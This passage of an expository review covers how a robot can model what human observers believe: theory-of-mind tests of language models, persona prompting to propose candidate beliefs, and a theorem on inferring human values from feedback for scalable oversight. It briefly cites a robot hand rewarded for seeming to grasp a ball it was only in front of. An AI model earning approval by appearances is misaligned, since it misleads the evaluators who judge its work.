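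The failures are clear, but the comparison with people is limited because people saw altered versions of only one of the 20 situations. The prompts also included some of what a robot would need to find out. One prompt, about a robot crossing a grid, states which route the observer expects and that she doesn't know about the blockades, so GPT-4 had to reason from a mental model that the researchers supplied. A robot whose set is missing a candidate needs help with the harder task of thinking of beliefs that nobody has listed.

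### Newer language models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the robot test with newer models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) provides the closest evidence, using stories about people instead of robots. The stories were newly written so that the language models couldn't have seen the answers in training, and they included the kinds of small change that had made GPT-3 fail. Averaged over the 14 items, Claude scored 71% with its reasoning mode on and 50% with it off. GPT-5 scored 68%, and DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini each scored 64%.

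The reasoning models lost most of their points on the same four items. Every model scored zero on all four except GPT-5, which got half marks on two. In one item, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude scored zero for answering that Adu would look on the chest, apparently because the flower is in plain view when Adu returns.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that such stories are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that traced many errors of this kind to a poor grasp of how the world works rather than a failure to represent beliefs. Either failure would matter for a robot. A detour won't surprise a supervisor who can see the rubble on her screen, so a stand-in for her has to work out what she can see.

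Simulated people's answers also depend on the persona they receive, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the response format, as *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes. A robot could ask the language model to answer as different personas, such as a night porter or a new nurse, and add the beliefs that come up to its candidate set. It should also vary the wording and the order of the options, because a belief that appears under only one phrasing may reflect that phrasing more than what porters or nurses believe.

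In this role, the language model only suggests candidate models, and the planner still checks each plan or explanation against all of them. A bad suggestion makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be, but a good one might add the model that was missing from the set, as in the walkway example.

### Covering the true model

The robot may not need the observer's exact model if another model gives the same answers. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make this idea precise for a different problem, inferring what people value from their feedback on an AI system's behaviour. They cite an experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball, although the hand was only in front of the ball. Given the evaluators' beliefs, a system could have inferred that they value grasping. The reward functions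 in *Expectation Alignment* can similarly mislead a robot because they reflect what the user believes about it.

In their theory, a person values behaviour for its features. If fᵢ(x) is how strongly behaviour x really has feature i, bᵢ(o) is how strongly the person believes the feature is present after seeing observation o, and rᵢ is the value of the feature to that person, then

true value of x = Σ fᵢ(x) rᵢ

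feedback on o = Σ bᵢ(o) rᵢ

A belief model consists of the features, the functions f and b, and the values of r considered possible. The system has the feedback and must find the true value of r. In one example, a child named Alice rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4. These ratings, together with how strongly she thinks each story has each of four features, determine a unique solution. Alice values non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1, moral lessons at −1 and rule-breaking at −2.

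Feedback can't show how an evaluator values a feature they never notice. If someone rates computer code without ever spotting a security flaw, the ratings are equally consistent with liking flaws and hating them. Lang and Forré call this uncertainty the ambiguity, and a model is complete if it has none. In their example, adding one piece of code in which the evaluator notices a flaw removes the ambiguity, even if another flaw goes unnoticed.

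One belief model covers another if, for every r that is possible in the second model, some r in the first gives the same true values for all behaviour and the same feedback on all observations. The covering model can use entirely different features. Lang and Forré prove that

- a covering model can always represent the person's true values and feedback;
- its ambiguity is at least as large as that of the true model;
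- if it is complete, any r that fits the feedback gives the correct true values.

The formula for the last result contains a misprint that equates the true values with the feedback, but the proof has the correct version.

The theorem removes the need to know the true model, but it assumes that the chosen model covers the true one exactly, which nobody can check directly without knowing the true model. Lang and Forré leave approximate coverage to later work. The theorem also assumes that the system knows the feedback on every observation.

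Making the model larger is safer, but the larger model may not be complete. In another example, a robot hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid while the evaluator watches from below. The evaluator values mirror-image scenes equally, and a covering model that builds this in is complete. A larger model that allows mirror-image scenes to have different values also covers the true model but isn't complete. Pressing the button could be worth 1 more in one scene and 1 less in its mirror image, and because the two look the same from below, the difference would cancel out in the feedback.

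For practical use, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may be rich enough to include human concepts. They would then imitate the evaluator's limited understanding, for example by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version from its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments. A prompt might change what the model writes without changing the internal representations that the method uses.

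An idea similar to their theorem applies to explicable planning, though the theorem itself doesn't. One mental model can replace another for choosing a route if both give every route the same score. In the three-route example, an observer with M1 thinks A, B and C take 14, 6 and 9 minutes. Someone who thinks they take 11, 3 and 6 minutes has a model outside the candidate set, but it gives the same scores of 8, 0 and 3, so M1 can replace it.

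If the robot explains itself, M1 no longer covers the observer whose model is missing from the set. Suppose the robot takes B and states the true times of B and C, 12 and 16 minutes. An observer with M1 now thinks B is the fastest route, but the other observer still thinks A takes 11 minutes and expects the robot to take it. The robot may therefore need a larger set of models to choose explanations than to choose routes.

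### How large to make the set

Whether to add a candidate depends on how it would change the robot's behavior. Adding the walkway to an annotated model lengthens the explanation by at most one correction, which the supervisor could hear in a few seconds. Under the worst-case rule for routes, however, a candidate with a 1% probability can determine the robot's route, as M3 did. A designer can therefore include many doubtful beliefs when the robot can correct them, but should be stricter about candidates that could cause a detour.

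A catch-all candidate, meaning an observer who might believe anything, can't replace specific candidates. Such an observer could find any route extremely surprising, so including her would make every route equally bad under the worst-case rule. Under the expected rule, a robot that has no information about what she expects would assign her the same score for every route, so including her wouldn't change how the routes rank.

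The catch-all does affect the choice once travel time also counts, because it reduces the importance of the score. At p = 0.6, the robot in the three-route example takes the hedged route C only if the weight on the score is above about 6.7. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that neither M1 nor M2 is right, that threshold rises to about 7.4. Doubt about the candidate set therefore makes this robot slightly less willing to take a detour, because the detour may not suit the observer.

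The robot also has more reason to ask a question when it doubts its set of models, but the question has to allow for answers it hasn't anticipated. If it asks the supervisor which way she expected it to go, she can tell it about the walkway, whereas asking whether she thinks the north corridor is open would only tell it about the corridor.
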